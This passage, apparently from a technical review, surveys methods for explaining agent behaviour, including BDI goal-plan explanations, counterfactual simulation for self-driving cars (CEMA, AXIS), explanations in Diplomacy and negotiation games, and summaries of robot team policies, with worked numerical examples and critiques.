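In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) repeated the exercise with an imaginary phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its owner a bus ticket. Including a preference multiplied the odds that people would favour an explanation by about 11. A belief multiplied them by 2.3 and a desire by 1.7, while a link to a later action cut them by about two thirds. The figure for links is hard to interpret because only one explanation contained a link and it was also the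 longest, but Harbers and colleagues had also found links unpopular. People's favourite explanation combined preferences with beliefs and was longer than either alone, so they did not simply want short answers.

These results support including preferences in explanations, but in Winikoff's 2026 study, neither full nor contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. The study divided 104 people into three groups, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone and received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. People who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who read full ones, with median scores on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. In two of the six scenarios, people with full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than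 people with none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex.

People preferred the contrastive explanations in two scenarios and the full ones in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. It therefore didn't help anyone who wondered why the agent flipped the pancake at that moment. The trust results need repeating because the groups were small and Winikoff excluded 27 people whose answers to two sets of questions about trust disagreed.

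All three studies measured what people thought of the explanations or the systems. None used Langley and colleagues' prediction test, although knowing that Jo ranks quality above price should help people pass it.

### One log, three readers

The right amount of detail also depends on who is asking. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same logs to produce separate explanations for developers, designers and end users. The software records events as the agent runs and turns them into a sequence of plain sentences, called a narrative. To explain an event, the software picks out the earlier events in the narrative that caused it.

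The example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner, subject to a daily limit. When it refuses a request, the domain-level explanation, meant for the owner, is that the request went over the limit. The design-level explanation is that the robot told the owner about the limit because it was following its plan for handling a failed goal. The implementation-level explanation lists the plan's code, the message the robot sent and the start of each reasoning cycle. It ends by recording the goal of giving the owner a beer as "achieved", presumably because the plan for refusing ran to completion, even though the owner got no beer. That entry would baffle an owner, though a developer may know how to read it.

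Formally, each level i has a set of events Eᵢ and two functions. The mapping function bᵢ connects an event to the events it summarises one level down, and the explanation function ρᵢ connects an event to its causes on the same level. Every event above the bottom level must summarise at least one event below it. If one design-level event explains another, the corresponding events in the implementation must be related in the same way. These requirements usefully prevent the simpler account from including an event or a cause with no basis in the log. But Yan and colleagues leave the definition of a cause to whoever builds each level, and concede that the quality of the explanations depends on that definition.

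The beer robot also shows why some people need more than a simple explanation. Its refusal message gives the limit as ten beers a day, but in the program that Yan and colleagues print, the robot refuses only if the owner has already had more than ten, so it would serve an eleventh. An explanation that mentions "the daily limit" would not reveal this mistake, but a developer who could see the rule and the count might spot it.

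Yan and colleagues' prototype produces the explanations for developers and designers. The explanation for end users requires knowledge of what the system is for, which Yan and colleagues suggest taking from use cases (written descriptions of how people should be able to use the system). They have not built that level, so the explanation for the beer drinker is only an illustration.

### Roles, rules and organisations

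A log of one agent's beliefs and goals leaves out much of what happens in a group. In *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Yan, Burattini and colleagues extended their framework to cover the environment that agents share, the organisation they belong to, and the interactions among all of these. The framework uses a style of programming in which shared objects, roles and norms (rules about what agents must or may do) are separate parts of the program, and each can log its own events.

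In one example, a man called Giacomo wants a house built. Software agents representing companies bid for jobs in electronic auctions, and the winners take on roles such as bricklayer. Someone might ask why company A did not win the job of laying the floors (it charged more), or why the organisation has not yet activated the bricklayer's norm for laying floors (the site is not ready). They might also ask why company E became the bricklayer. It did so because, under the organisation's rules, winning the auction counts as taking on the role. E's own desires and preferences would not explain this, because the rule belongs to the organisation.

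A program that represents the dependencies between tasks in this way could also report why the rescue team's fire burned until last.

How informative an explanation is still depends on how the software links events. One rule that Yan and colleagues suggest explains an event by the creation of the thing it belongs to. Under this rule, the bricklayer has a duty to lay floors because the building scheme exists, which is true but gives Giacomo almost no information. Another rule traces a bid to the company's decision to make it, which is more informative, but the software must then match logs that may come from different machines. The implementation is unfinished, and the answers about Giacomo's house are examples of what it should eventually produce.

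*Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations need explaining in their own right. Suppose an organisation's productivity falls after some operators postpone a task and a manager adopts a new procedure. They each had a reason for what they did, but nobody intended the fall, so no one's intentions explain it.

As with the deadlocked loan agents, a good explanation would cover both the individual actions and the connections between them. In an organisation, some of those connections are written down as roles, plans and norms, and someone can ask why they are there. To answer, an explainer needs the requirements the designers were trying to meet as well as a log of the run.

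According to research reviewed by Yan, Nardin and colleagues, people explain different kinds of groups differently. They tend to explain a crowd of unconnected shoppers by circumstances, such as a sale, and a group of friends shopping together by what the friends wanted. With groups of agents, the kind of group also affects who can explain it. In something like an ant colony, no member has a representation of the organisation, so only an outside observer can explain it. Agents that build up their own patterns of cooperation can each describe the part they know, though their accounts may conflict. If a designer has built the organisation into the agents' code without giving them a description of it, the designer can explain the intention behind it but the agents cannot. Agents that can read the organisation's rules can explain it themselves, and Yan, Nardin and colleagues expect this arrangement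 to give the fullest explanations. Their paper is conceptual and does not present a working system.

### When there is no tree to read

Answers read off a goal-plan tree are exact only if the agent chooses in the way the tree describes. For example, Winikoff's rules treat any option that was available but not chosen as one the agent valued less. If the program simply takes the first usable plan on a list, the explanation would include a preference that the agent doesn't have. Winikoff provides a separate kind of branch for options that the agent considers in a fixed order, where the explanation includes only the earlier options that were unavailable, but the person who draws the tree has to choose the right kind of branch. Rodriguez and Thangarajah note that Winikoff and colleagues' original method existed only as prototypes for testing the rules, outside any agent programming language. They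 would rather build explanation into the agent, so that each decision automatically produces a record of what triggered it, what information the agent consulted, how it processed that information and what it did.

Even a correct tree covers only the options its designer included, so it can explain why Jo chose the shop over the kitchen but not why Jo never thought of tea.

A policy learned by trial and error offers no such tree. One response is to infer goals from behaviour, as Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, does with recordings of self-driving cars. The analyst first names a possible desire, such as letting a pedestrian cross, and defines it as taking a certain action in a certain kind of situation. From the recordings, a program estimates how often the car takes each action a in each state s, and how often that leads to each next state s′. The probability of one step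 is

P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The car's "intention" in state s is the total probability of the paths from s that end in the desired action. If braking raises the intention to avoid a collision, the explanation is that the car braked to avoid a collision.

The formula multiplies what the car chooses by what the world does next, so a high score may mean that the car is pursuing the goal or merely that the goal is easy to reach. A car stuck in a traffic jam would score highly for keeping below the speed limit whatever it was trying to do. Montese is trying to distinguish these cases by calculating the highest score the car could reach if it chose every action with that goal in mind. The method can find only desires that the analyst has thought to test, whereas a BDI agent's goals are written in its program.

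Language models pose a different problem because they can readily state goals and beliefs that may not have influenced what they did. Montese asks whether reliable explanations are always possible for agents that contain language models.

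## Explaining a choice by simulating the alternatives

People can often run an agent again under different conditions, as Debrief did with its simulated pilot, even if the agent's program contains no readable goals or plans. A self-driving car's lane change is harder to explain because whether it was worthwhile depends on what the other drivers would have done next, so the simulator has to include those drivers.

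*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind called CEMA and tests it in simulated traffic. CEMA requires only a model that can simulate how a situation unfolds many times, with some randomness. It does not need a causal diagram drawn up in advance, which would be hard to keep up to date on a busy road.

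CEMA follows a psychological theory about how people decide which causes to mention. According to the theory, people imagine several ways events could have gone, mostly close to what really happened, and pick out whatever tends to accompany the outcome. If a barn burns down after someone drops a cigarette, people mention the cigarette and not the oxygen in the air, because in the cases they imagine, the barn burns when the cigarette is dropped and not otherwise, while oxygen is always present.

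### From one lane change to a hundred futures

CEMA rolls the recorded situation back to a moment before the action the user asked about, then runs the simulator forward, 100 times in the main tests. In each run, CEMA picks the other vehicles' destinations and paths at random, weighted by the probabilities the car assigns them, and the car plans its own route as usual. CEMA records whether the car took the action, how well the run went for the car, and what the other vehicles did.

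From these runs it produces two kinds of explanation. A teleological explanation gives the purpose of the action. The car's reward has several components, such as travel time and collisions, and for each component j CEMA calculates

Δⱼ = (average of rⱼ in runs with the action) − (average of rⱼ in runs without it)

The component with the largest difference, in either direction, comes first in the explanation.

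A mechanistic explanation gives the events that prompted the action. CEMA describes each run by yes-or-no features, such as whether the vehicle ahead slowed down. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple formula that predicts from these features whether the car takes the action. The features with the largest weights become the explanation.

Suppose that a car changes lanes in 60 of 100 simulated futures.

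| | Car changes lanes | Car stays in its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slows | 50 | 10 |
| Vehicle ahead does not slow | 10 | 30 |
| All futures | 60 | 40 |
| Average time to reach the goal | 20 seconds | 26 seconds |

The difference in travel time is 20 − 26 = −6 seconds. If none of the futures ends in a collision, the difference in collisions is zero, so the explanation is that the car changed lanes to reach its goal sooner.

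The car changes lanes in 50 of the 60 futures in which the vehicle ahead slows (83 percent) and in 10 of the 40 in which it doesn't (25 percent). The odds of a lane change are 5 to 1 when the vehicle slows and 1 to 3 when it doesn't, so slowing makes them 15 times as high. In a regression that explains the lane change with this feature alone, its weight would be the natural logarithm of 15, about 2.7. Suppose a vehicle behind speeds up in 30 of the 60 futures with a lane change and 20 of the 40 without. Both are half the time, so this feature alone would get a weight of zero.

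I have used one set of futures for both calculations, but CEMA generates two. It rolls back only to the moment before the action to find the action's purpose. For the second set, it goes back to the start of whatever the car was doing before the action, so that earlier events can also vary. It uses this set to find what prompted the action, splitting each run at the moment of the action and analysing the two parts separately. In one test, another vehicle cut in while moving faster than the car and was slower than the car afterwards. Averaging over the whole run could have hidden both facts.

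### Why the comparison can mislead

Gyevnar and colleagues model the subtraction on randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the treatment. But the car doesn't change lanes at random. In the invented case, it mostly changes lanes when the vehicle ahead slows, so the two groups of futures differ in traffic as well as in the car's choice.

Suppose the trip always takes 20 seconds if the car changes lanes. If it stays in its lane, the trip takes 44 seconds when the vehicle ahead slows and 20 seconds otherwise. The averages are still 20 and 26 seconds, a difference of six, but the lane change saves 24 seconds when the vehicle ahead slows and nothing when it doesn't.

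Other numbers can even reverse the answer. Suppose that when the vehicle ahead slows, the trip takes 28 seconds with a lane change and 34 without, and that when it doesn't slow, the trip takes 18 seconds with a lane change and 20 without. Changing lanes is faster in both situations, but the averages are about 26 seconds with a lane change and 23.5 without, because most of the lane changes happen when the vehicle ahead slows. CEMA's shorter rollback for this calculation should reduce the problem, since every simulated future then starts from the same traffic. But it can't eliminate the problem if what the other vehicles do next affects both the car's choice and its travel time.

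The regression weights also need careful interpretation. In a simulator where drivers react to one another, a driver might brake because the car has changed lanes in front of them. This braking would happen mostly in futures with a lane change, so it would look like a cause of the lane change when it was an effect.

### Tests on the road

The car in the tests used a planner called IGP2, which predicts where nearby vehicles are going and chooses manoeuvres by simulating their outcomes. CEMA also used IGP2 as its simulator.

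In one of the four situations Gyevnar and colleagues tested, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car moves to the left lane. CEMA answered that the lane change would reduce the time to the goal, that the other vehicle would be slower than the car, and that the other vehicle would slow down and turn right. When asked what would have happened if that vehicle had not cut in, CEMA answered that the car would have gone straight.

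In the other three, the car doesn't wait because it has worked out what another driver intends. At a crossroads, it turns while a vehicle with priority is waiting to turn left. It enters a roundabout because the vehicle already there has moved to the outer lane and is about to leave. It joins a queue of traffic because another driver has stopped to leave a gap. A passenger might find any of these moves alarming, so the explanation has to include the other driver's intentions as well as the time saved.

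The causes that CEMA ranked highest agreed with explanations that IGP2's designers had published earlier. The designers knew the planner well, but two of them also worked on CEMA, so those two were not independent judges.

To test whether irrelevant vehicles would affect CEMA's explanations, the researchers expanded the lane-change scenario to 20 vehicles, which produced 180 features, most with no influence on the car. When there are more features than simulated futures, some are bound to match the lane changes by chance, but CEMA still identified the same main causes. It also did so in the crossroads and queue scenarios with 16 vehicles.

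They then varied the number of futures from 5 to 100 and made the predictions about other drivers less certain. If θᵢ is the predicted probability that a driver takes path i, and there are d possible paths, the adjusted probability is

φᵢ = (θᵢ + α) / (1 + dα)

Setting α to 0.1 changes path probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0 to about 0.83, 0.09 and 0.08. The main tests used this setting because, without it, a hundred simulated futures might include almost none in which the driver does something else, and CEMA would have little to compare. At the highest setting, 31.62, each path has a probability of about a third. The regression weights changed little over this range, and CEMA usually found the main causes even from small samples.

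These results are useful, but they cover only some of the ways a simulator can be wrong. The simulated car still made decisions exactly as the real one did, because both used IGP2.

### What people thought of the explanations

In a first survey, 54 people watched short animations and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. They gave 408 explanations of the four scenarios. After removing 26 that contained no useful information, the researchers picked 25 good ones for each scenario.

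In a second survey, 200 other people rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and carefully chosen human ones from 1 to 5. CEMA's scored about 3.3. The human explanations scored slightly lower, though the difference was statistically significant only when the survey did not label which explanations came from CEMA. This is a respectable result for a program that builds its sentences from a fixed grammar.

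Half of the 200 participants answered nine questions about their trust in self-driving cars before seeing any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. On a five-point scale, trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group. That group agreed more that the cars' decisions were predictable (3.33 against 3.10), but the two groups gave almost the same ratings for reliability (2.32 against 2.30). Since everyone read human explanations as well as CEMA's, the study can't show that CEMA's explanations caused the higher trust.

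Trust was low in both groups. Several participants said they would prefer the car to drive more cautiously. If someone thinks a car should always wait at a roundabout, telling them that it saved time by not waiting may only confirm their objection.

### Letting a language model choose the experiments

CEMA requires users to ask about an action in a fixed format, and its simulator has to assign probabilities to what every agent might do. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) replaces CEMA's random sampling with a language model that chooses which alternatives to simulate. The system, AXIS, gives the model the user's question and a text description of the scene, and the model can send the simulator four kinds of query.

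| Query | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| add | Puts a new vehicle on the road with a given destination | What if another car were coming from the left? |
| remove | Deletes a vehicle and reruns the scene | What if vehicle 1 had not been there? |
| whatif | Forces a vehicle to take certain actions from a given time | What if the car had stayed in its lane? |
| what | Looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time | What was vehicle 2 doing at step 60? |

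After each query, the model receives the result as text, including the effect on the car's rewards, and writes a provisional explanation. It can continue for up to ten rounds, or stop earlier if it has enough information, and then writes a final answer.

In one example, the model has to explain why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. It looks up vehicle 1, which was merging into vehicle 0's lane. When the model simulates the scene without vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. When it keeps vehicle 1 and forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane, the trip is less safe and less efficient. The model also looks up vehicle 2, which was giving way and had no influence on the decision. Its explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 blocked its path.

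Removing a vehicle tests its influence more directly than checking how its behaviour correlates with the car's, because only one thing changes at the start of the run. But the answer comes from a single simulated future, which may not be typical. It also depends on the language model choosing a relevant test.

The researchers compared AXIS with the same language models working from the description alone. In the lane-change scenario, GPT-4.1 without the simulator attributed vehicle 0's move to vehicle 1 having "moved ahead, creating space". With the simulator, it correctly explained that vehicle 0 was avoiding vehicle 1.

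The experiments tested five models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles, using 22 questions in all. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's description. It also read each explanation with the scene description and tried to pick the vehicle's goal and next manoeuvre from four options each.

| Model | Correctness, alone → with AXIS | Goal predicted correctly | Next manoeuvre predicted correctly |
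|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, and explanations from four of them helped the grader predict the goal. Predictions of the next manoeuvre improved for two models and got worse for three. Without any explanation, the grader predicted 56 percent of the goals and 53 percent of the manoeuvres, so several of the explanations did not help. There were only 22 questions, so GPT-4.1's improvement in goal prediction was from 13 right answers to 16, and many of the gains in the table are within the margin of error.

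The comparison also favours AXIS because each score comes from the round the grader rated highest for correctness and overall quality. The models stopped after about five rounds on average, so AXIS usually had several chances to produce a good explanation, while the model working alone had one. A user would have no grader to pick out the best round. However, the researchers report that explanations from intermediate rounds sometimes beat the baseline too, which suggests that selection doesn't fully explain AXIS's advantage.

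A language model is a questionable substitute for a human reader here. It gave lower scores to explanations that left out exact times and distances, though most passengers wouldn't want those details, and longer explanations seemed to make its predictions worse. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a study with people.

AXIS had the most trouble when other drivers behaved strangely or were out of sight. In one scenario, another vehicle stops as if to turn left, then drives straight on and collides with the turning car. The language models mostly treated all drivers as rational, so they never used the simulator to test what would happen if one wasn't. An earlier version of the paper, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), reports that in this scenario, averaged over all rounds, the grader became worse at predicting the car's next manoeuvre for four of the five models. For GPT-4.1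 and DeepSeek-V3, it went from always right to always wrong, though there were only two questions. In scenarios with hidden vehicles, the models either missed them or treated every vehicle except the one in question as hidden.

*TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a related system for reinforcement learning agents that lets users ask about a different style of behaviour as well as a different action. Many other counterfactual methods for such agents look for a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactuals to reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. The driving tests are more realistic, but IGP2 is a planner that searches through options, not a learned policy.

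### When other agents have interests of their own

A driver who leaves a gap wants nothing from the car that takes it, but a player in a mixed-motive game also has to consider whom to help, whom to oppose and how the others will interpret its actions. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) argues that an explanation should cover three levels.

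- **Strategic:** what an agent gains depends on other agents' decisions as well as its own.
- **Situational:** the state of the game and the agents' policies give some of them reasons to cooperate and others reasons to compete.
- **Diplomatic:** an action conveys information to the other agents, which can affect what they do later.

Their main example is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers compete for territory and all move at the same time. In the version they use, players can't talk, so an army's movements are the only way to show friendship or hostility. Suppose Austria attacks Italy and helps Turkey defend Constantinople. The attack's success depends on Italy's move, Turkey's value as a partner depends on the position, and the help may persuade Turkey to cooperate next turn.

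One method estimates what an action is worth to every player. It fixes Austria's move, simulates the next turn many times while the other players follow their own policies, and averages each player's utility. The utility of one simulated turn is

u = R + γV(s′)

where R is the player's immediate reward, V(s′) is an estimate of its future rewards from the new position s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of those later rewards. A move that is good for Austria and Turkey but bad for Italy is friendly to one and hostile to the other.

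A second method shows the move each of the other players made most often in those simulations. This gives Austria's action a concrete context, but it can make one future look more certain than it is. If each of the six other players makes its most common move half the time, independently of the others, all six moves occur together in less than 2 percent of turns.

Orner and colleagues estimate which players share interests by calculating the correlation between each pair of players' utilities in simulations where everyone moves freely. Suppose that in four simulated turns Austria gets utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, Turkey gets 3, 4, 1 and 2, and Italy gets 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 0.6 between Austria and Turkey and −1 between Austria and Italy. Austria and Turkey therefore tend to do well together, while Austria gains when Italy loses.

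A positive correlation doesn't prove that two players are helping each other, because both might benefit whenever a third player does badly. Orner and colleagues therefore interpret the correlation as friendliness only where one player's actions can affect the other's payoff.

To check the correlations, two human players named friends and enemies in 30 Diplomacy positions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.74 for the stronger player's enemies, compared with 0.55 for a random ranking and 0.63 for ranking players by how much territory they held. For that player's friends it scored 0.66, not much better than the 0.58 for a random ranking. Its results matched the weaker player's opinions more closely. But this test relies on the agents playing like people. If they don't, the correlations could describe the agents accurately and still differ from a human expert's opinions.

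### Do the explanations improve decisions?

Orner and colleagues recruited 26 Diplomacy players and analysed the answers of 23, after excluding those who failed a test of the rules or gave inconsistent answers. Each player saw three positions. For each position, they rated two possible strategies, read an explanation and rated the strategies again. One strategy counts as better than the other if the simulations gave it a higher expected utility.

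| Explanation | Raised rating of better strategy | Lowered rating of worse strategy | Reported better understanding of friends and enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable moves | 57% | 52% | 23% |
| Utilities and shared interests | 65% | 43% | 36% |
| All three methods | 65% | 57% | 41% |

The changes were statistically significant except for the effect of showing probable moves on understanding. It makes sense that showing probable moves helps people choose a strategy more than it helps them understand alliances. Players also rated the combined explanation highest on six of seven qualities, all except simplicity, but the sample was too small to establish differences on any one quality.

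The second study used a negotiation game inspired by the prisoner's dilemma. Three robbery suspects exchange private messages, then each declares the other two innocent or guilty. Each gets five years in prison if everyone says "innocent" and 20 if everyone says "guilty". If two protect each other and blame the third, they go free and the third gets 20 years. GPT-4 played the suspects with three personalities: a con artist, a trusting "simple person" and a mostly honest politician.

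The utility estimates show how much one message can matter. After a friendly message from the politician to the simple person, the expected sentences were 5 years for the politician, 2 for the simple person and 17 for the con artist. After a hostile message, they were 14 years for the politician, 18 for the simple person and 0 for the con artist.

Thirty-eight graduate students in computer science chose between two messages before and after seeing the expected sentences and the measure of friendliness. The researchers excluded five who said they didn't understand the explanations. Among the remaining 33, support for the message with the higher expected utility rose in 73 percent of cases and fell in 5 percent. Opinions about which of the other suspects was more trustworthy moved as expected in 59 percent of cases, and participants reported a better understanding of the messages' effects in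 30 percent. Because of the exclusions, the study can't show how well the explanations work for everyone who reads them.

In both studies, people moved towards the option that the explanation presented as better. That was reasonable if the simulations were right, but their answers don't show that they would have won more games or negotiated shorter sentences. An explanation with wrong numbers might have been just as persuasive.

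Explanations also changed GPT-4's choices. When Orner and colleagues asked it to choose between two messages without an explanation, it picked the first one in 291 of 300 trials. With an explanation, it chose the message with the higher expected utility in 275 trials, up from 141.

### The most likely words and the most likely outcome

Orner and colleagues left probable replies out of the negotiation study because the method had given a misleading result. A language model can write many different messages in the same situation, so counting to find the most common one is impractical. The researchers instead used greedy decoding, which builds a message piece by piece, always taking the most likely next piece of text.

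In one case, greedy decoding predicted that the con artist would go free and the other two would each get 20 years. When the agents chose their words with the normal amount of randomness, the game never ended that way.

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely message. Suppose a message starts with "Let's" 60 percent of the time and "I" 40 percent of the time. "Let's" leads to three equally likely continuations, while "I" leads to only one. Greedy decoding starts with "Let's" and produces a message with a 20 percent chance of occurring, although the message starting with "I" has a 40 percent chance. In a negotiation, each reply depends on the messages before it, so one unusual message can send the conversation in an unusual direction. Running the conversation many times and counting how it ends would be slower but much more reliable.

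### When the simulator is wrong

CEMA, AXIS and the game methods all rely on a simulator that predicts the world well enough, including what other agents will do. This was mostly true by design in the tests, because the simulated cars used the planner under study and the simulated players used the same policies as the players in the game. It may not hold on a real road, where the other drivers are people.

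*ForSim* (2026) found that predicting the movements of other road users kept long traffic simulations more stable than having them repeat a constant action. How we model other road users can also change an explanation. Suppose a car changed lanes, and we simulate what would have happened if it had stayed in its lane. If the simulated driver behind keeps going at the same speed, they hit the car, and the lane change seems to have prevented a crash. If they brake, the lane change seems only to have saved time.

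An inaccurate simulator can still compare options well. In *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) trained models to predict networks of oscillators, units that each have their own rhythm but pull their neighbours towards a shared one. As the connections grew stronger, prediction errors over several steps grew faster than errors over one step. They then used a simplified model to choose a change to the network, such as removing a connection, that would synchronise the oscillators, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best one available. Choosing the change with the best predicted outcome gave a shortfall of 0.019, compared with 0.090 for choosing at random. Choosing the change whose effects the model could track most accurately gave a shortfall of 0.173, almost twice that of choosing at random.

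This suggests that "changing lanes was better than staying" may be true even if the simulator gets the details wrong. The result gives less support to an explanation of *why* changing lanes was better, because that explanation depends on those details. Oscillators also don't have goals or change their strategies, so the result may not carry over to drivers or negotiators.

Another difficulty is deciding what to keep the same when we change the past. CEMA generates new futures, so it describes what tends to happen from a given point, which may differ from what would have happened on that occasion. If the vehicle ahead braked because a dog ran into the road, a fresh simulation may leave out the dog. *Look Back* (2026) points out that an ordinary model has to predict what other agents contribute to an outcome, while a counterfactual model can use what they actually contributed. In its experiments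 with groups of learning agents, the counterfactual models were easier to learn. But other agents' behaviour shouldn't always stay the same. The dog would still have run into the road if our car had stayed in its lane, but the driver behind might have braked.

The effect of a simulator's errors on an explanation depends on whether the agent used the same simulator to decide. A car running IGP2 chooses its manoeuvres by simulating them. If it expected a lane change to save six seconds, "it changed lanes to save time" correctly states its reason, even if the lane change saved no time. If an observer uses a separate simulator to explain a learned policy, an error can make the explanation wrong about both the agent's reasons and what would happen on the road.

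Even an agent's own simulator shouldn't be the only source of reassurance. In CEMA's crossroads scenario, a passenger asks whether failing to stop could have caused a collision. The answer is no, because the other vehicle was turning left and had stopped. That answer relies on the same predictions that led the car to go ahead. In AXIS's collision scenario, the car made the same kind of prediction and was wrong. It would be more accurate to tell the passenger that the car *expected* the other vehicle to wait, which also gives an investigator a specific belief to check.

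Developers can easily check for some errors by comparing the simulator's predictions with what other drivers did, or by seeing whether different simulators give the same explanation. They can also rerun the situation unchanged and count how often the agent repeats its original choice. If a car that changed lanes does so again in only 2 of 100 reruns, the real car either made an unusual choice or differs from the simulated one, and either way an explanation based on two examples is weak.

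## Summarising how a trained team divides and orders its work

A simulator can help explain a single choice, but people who work alongside a team of robots also need to know what the team usually does. They may ask which robots clear the obstacle, or whether the team always helps the victim first. They can't read the answers directly from a learned policy, so researchers run the trained team many times and summarise its behaviour.

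*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarises a single agent's behaviour as a graph. Each point stands for a group of similar situations, such as every moment when a robot is carrying a parcel and the door is shut. Each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. CAPS, a later method covered in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also highlights the most important groups and describes each in a sentence.

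Summarising a team by drawing one such graph for each robot can be badly misleading. Suppose two robots clean a house. In 40 percent of runs, robot 1 starts in the kitchen and robot 2 in the hall. In 30 percent, robot 1 starts in the hall and robot 2 in the kitchen, and in the other 30 percent, robot 1 starts in the hall and robot 2 in the attic. Robot 1's most common first room is the hall (60 percent of runs), and so is robot 2's (40 percent). A reader of both summaries would expect both robots to start in the hall, which never happens.

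Decentralised control makes the job harder, because without a shared clock nobody can simply line up the robots' logs by time.

### Teams with a single controller

Boggess and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems by studying centrally controlled teams, whose single policy they could draw as one graph. The graph for the three rescue robots had 63 states and 577 transitions, far too many to read, so their program picked out the most probable path from start to finish. It then charted only the tasks completed along that path, with a row for each robot and a column for each stage. The path it picked is the run in which the team rescued the victim, cleared the obstacle and then put out the fire.

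The most probable path may still be uncommon. This one had eight states, with seven steps between them. If each step had a probability of 80 percent, the team would follow the whole path in about 21 percent of runs, though other paths might complete the tasks in the same order.

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a method that lets a robot answer questions about its own policy. Boggess and colleagues adapted it so that people could ask about a team's particular decisions. When they applied the original method to the team and asked when the drone rescues the victim, the answer included whether Ground 1 had detected the fire or the obstacle, but omitted that the drone needs a ground robot's help. Their version considers only the robots and tasks relevant to the question, and its answer mentions that the drone needs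 help. In a study with 116 people, correct answers rose from 2.3 to 5.2 out of 6. But an analyst has to tell the program which tasks need which robots, so the analyst already knew some of what it reports.

*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) describes a program that answers questions about sequences of tasks. A user might ask why two robots don't remove the obstacle before one of them fights the fire alone. The program searches the team's recorded behaviour for a path with that order. If it finds none, it runs the team again from the points that came closest. If that fails too, it finds the first task that blocks the requested sequence, gives a reason, corrects the request and repeats until the sequence matches one the team has carried out. The answer might be that the robots must fight the fire first, and that robot I needs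 robot III's help with the victim.

With these explanations, 88 participants answered an average of 3.1 out of 4 questions correctly, compared with 0.6 with explanations from a method adapted from single-agent work. The gap is less impressive than it looks because the adapted method reported only the first problem with a sequence. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could have answered their sample question correctly without knowing the second problem.

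### Merging the robots' logs

Boggess and colleagues' 2025 method is for decentralised teams. They start with a single run and list the tasks each robot completed, in order. They use each robot's rewards and the changes in its situation to tell when it finished a task. They assume that robots who share a task finish it at the same moment, so a shared task marks the same point in time in each of their lists.

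Suppose robot 1 does task A and then C; robot 2 does B, then C, then D; and robot 3 does only E. The program merges these lists into a Hasse diagram, a graph whose arrows run from each task to the tasks that came after it.

1. From robot 1's list, it creates A and C, with an arrow from the start to A and another from A to C.
2. From robot 2's list, it creates B, with an arrow from the start. C is already there, so it adds robot 2's name to C and draws an arrow from B. It then creates D, with an arrow from C.
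3. From robot 3's list, it creates E, with an arrow from the start.

The finished diagram shows that robots 1 and 2 did C together, after both A and B and before D. It doesn't show when E happened relative to any other task. If no two tasks finished at the same time, the five tasks could have happened in 10 different orders, because A and B can come in either order and E can go in any of five places. Without the logs, 120 orders would be possible.

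The last step removes redundant arrows. If a fourth robot had helped with A and then with D, its list would add an arrow from A to D. The diagram already leads from A to C and from C to D, so the program would delete the extra arrow.

Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram never contradicts a robot's log and that each robot's full sequence appears in it. This guarantee covers one run, and the diagram contains no more information than the logs. For the rescue team, it would still not show whether the obstacle or the fire was dealt with first.

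The gap also occurs outside robotics. Leslie Lamport's 1978 paper, *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system*, showed that "happened before" gives only a partial ordering of events in separate parts of a system, so some pairs of events have no definite order.

### Answering with "must" and "may"

To answer questions about what the team generally does, the program needs diagrams from many runs. Boggess and colleagues used 100.

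Suppose a user asks when robots 1 and 2 do task C. The program finds C in each diagram and separates the tasks with a known order relative to it from those without one. It then compares the points at which the two robots completed C with all other points in the diagrams, and looks for the shortest set of conditions that distinguishes the two groups of points.

This is where Boolean minimisation comes in, a standard way of shortening statements built from "and", "or" and "not". Imagine that the team also does a task F, sometimes before C and sometimes after it. A full description of the situations in which the robots do C would be

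(A and B and F) or (A and B and not F)

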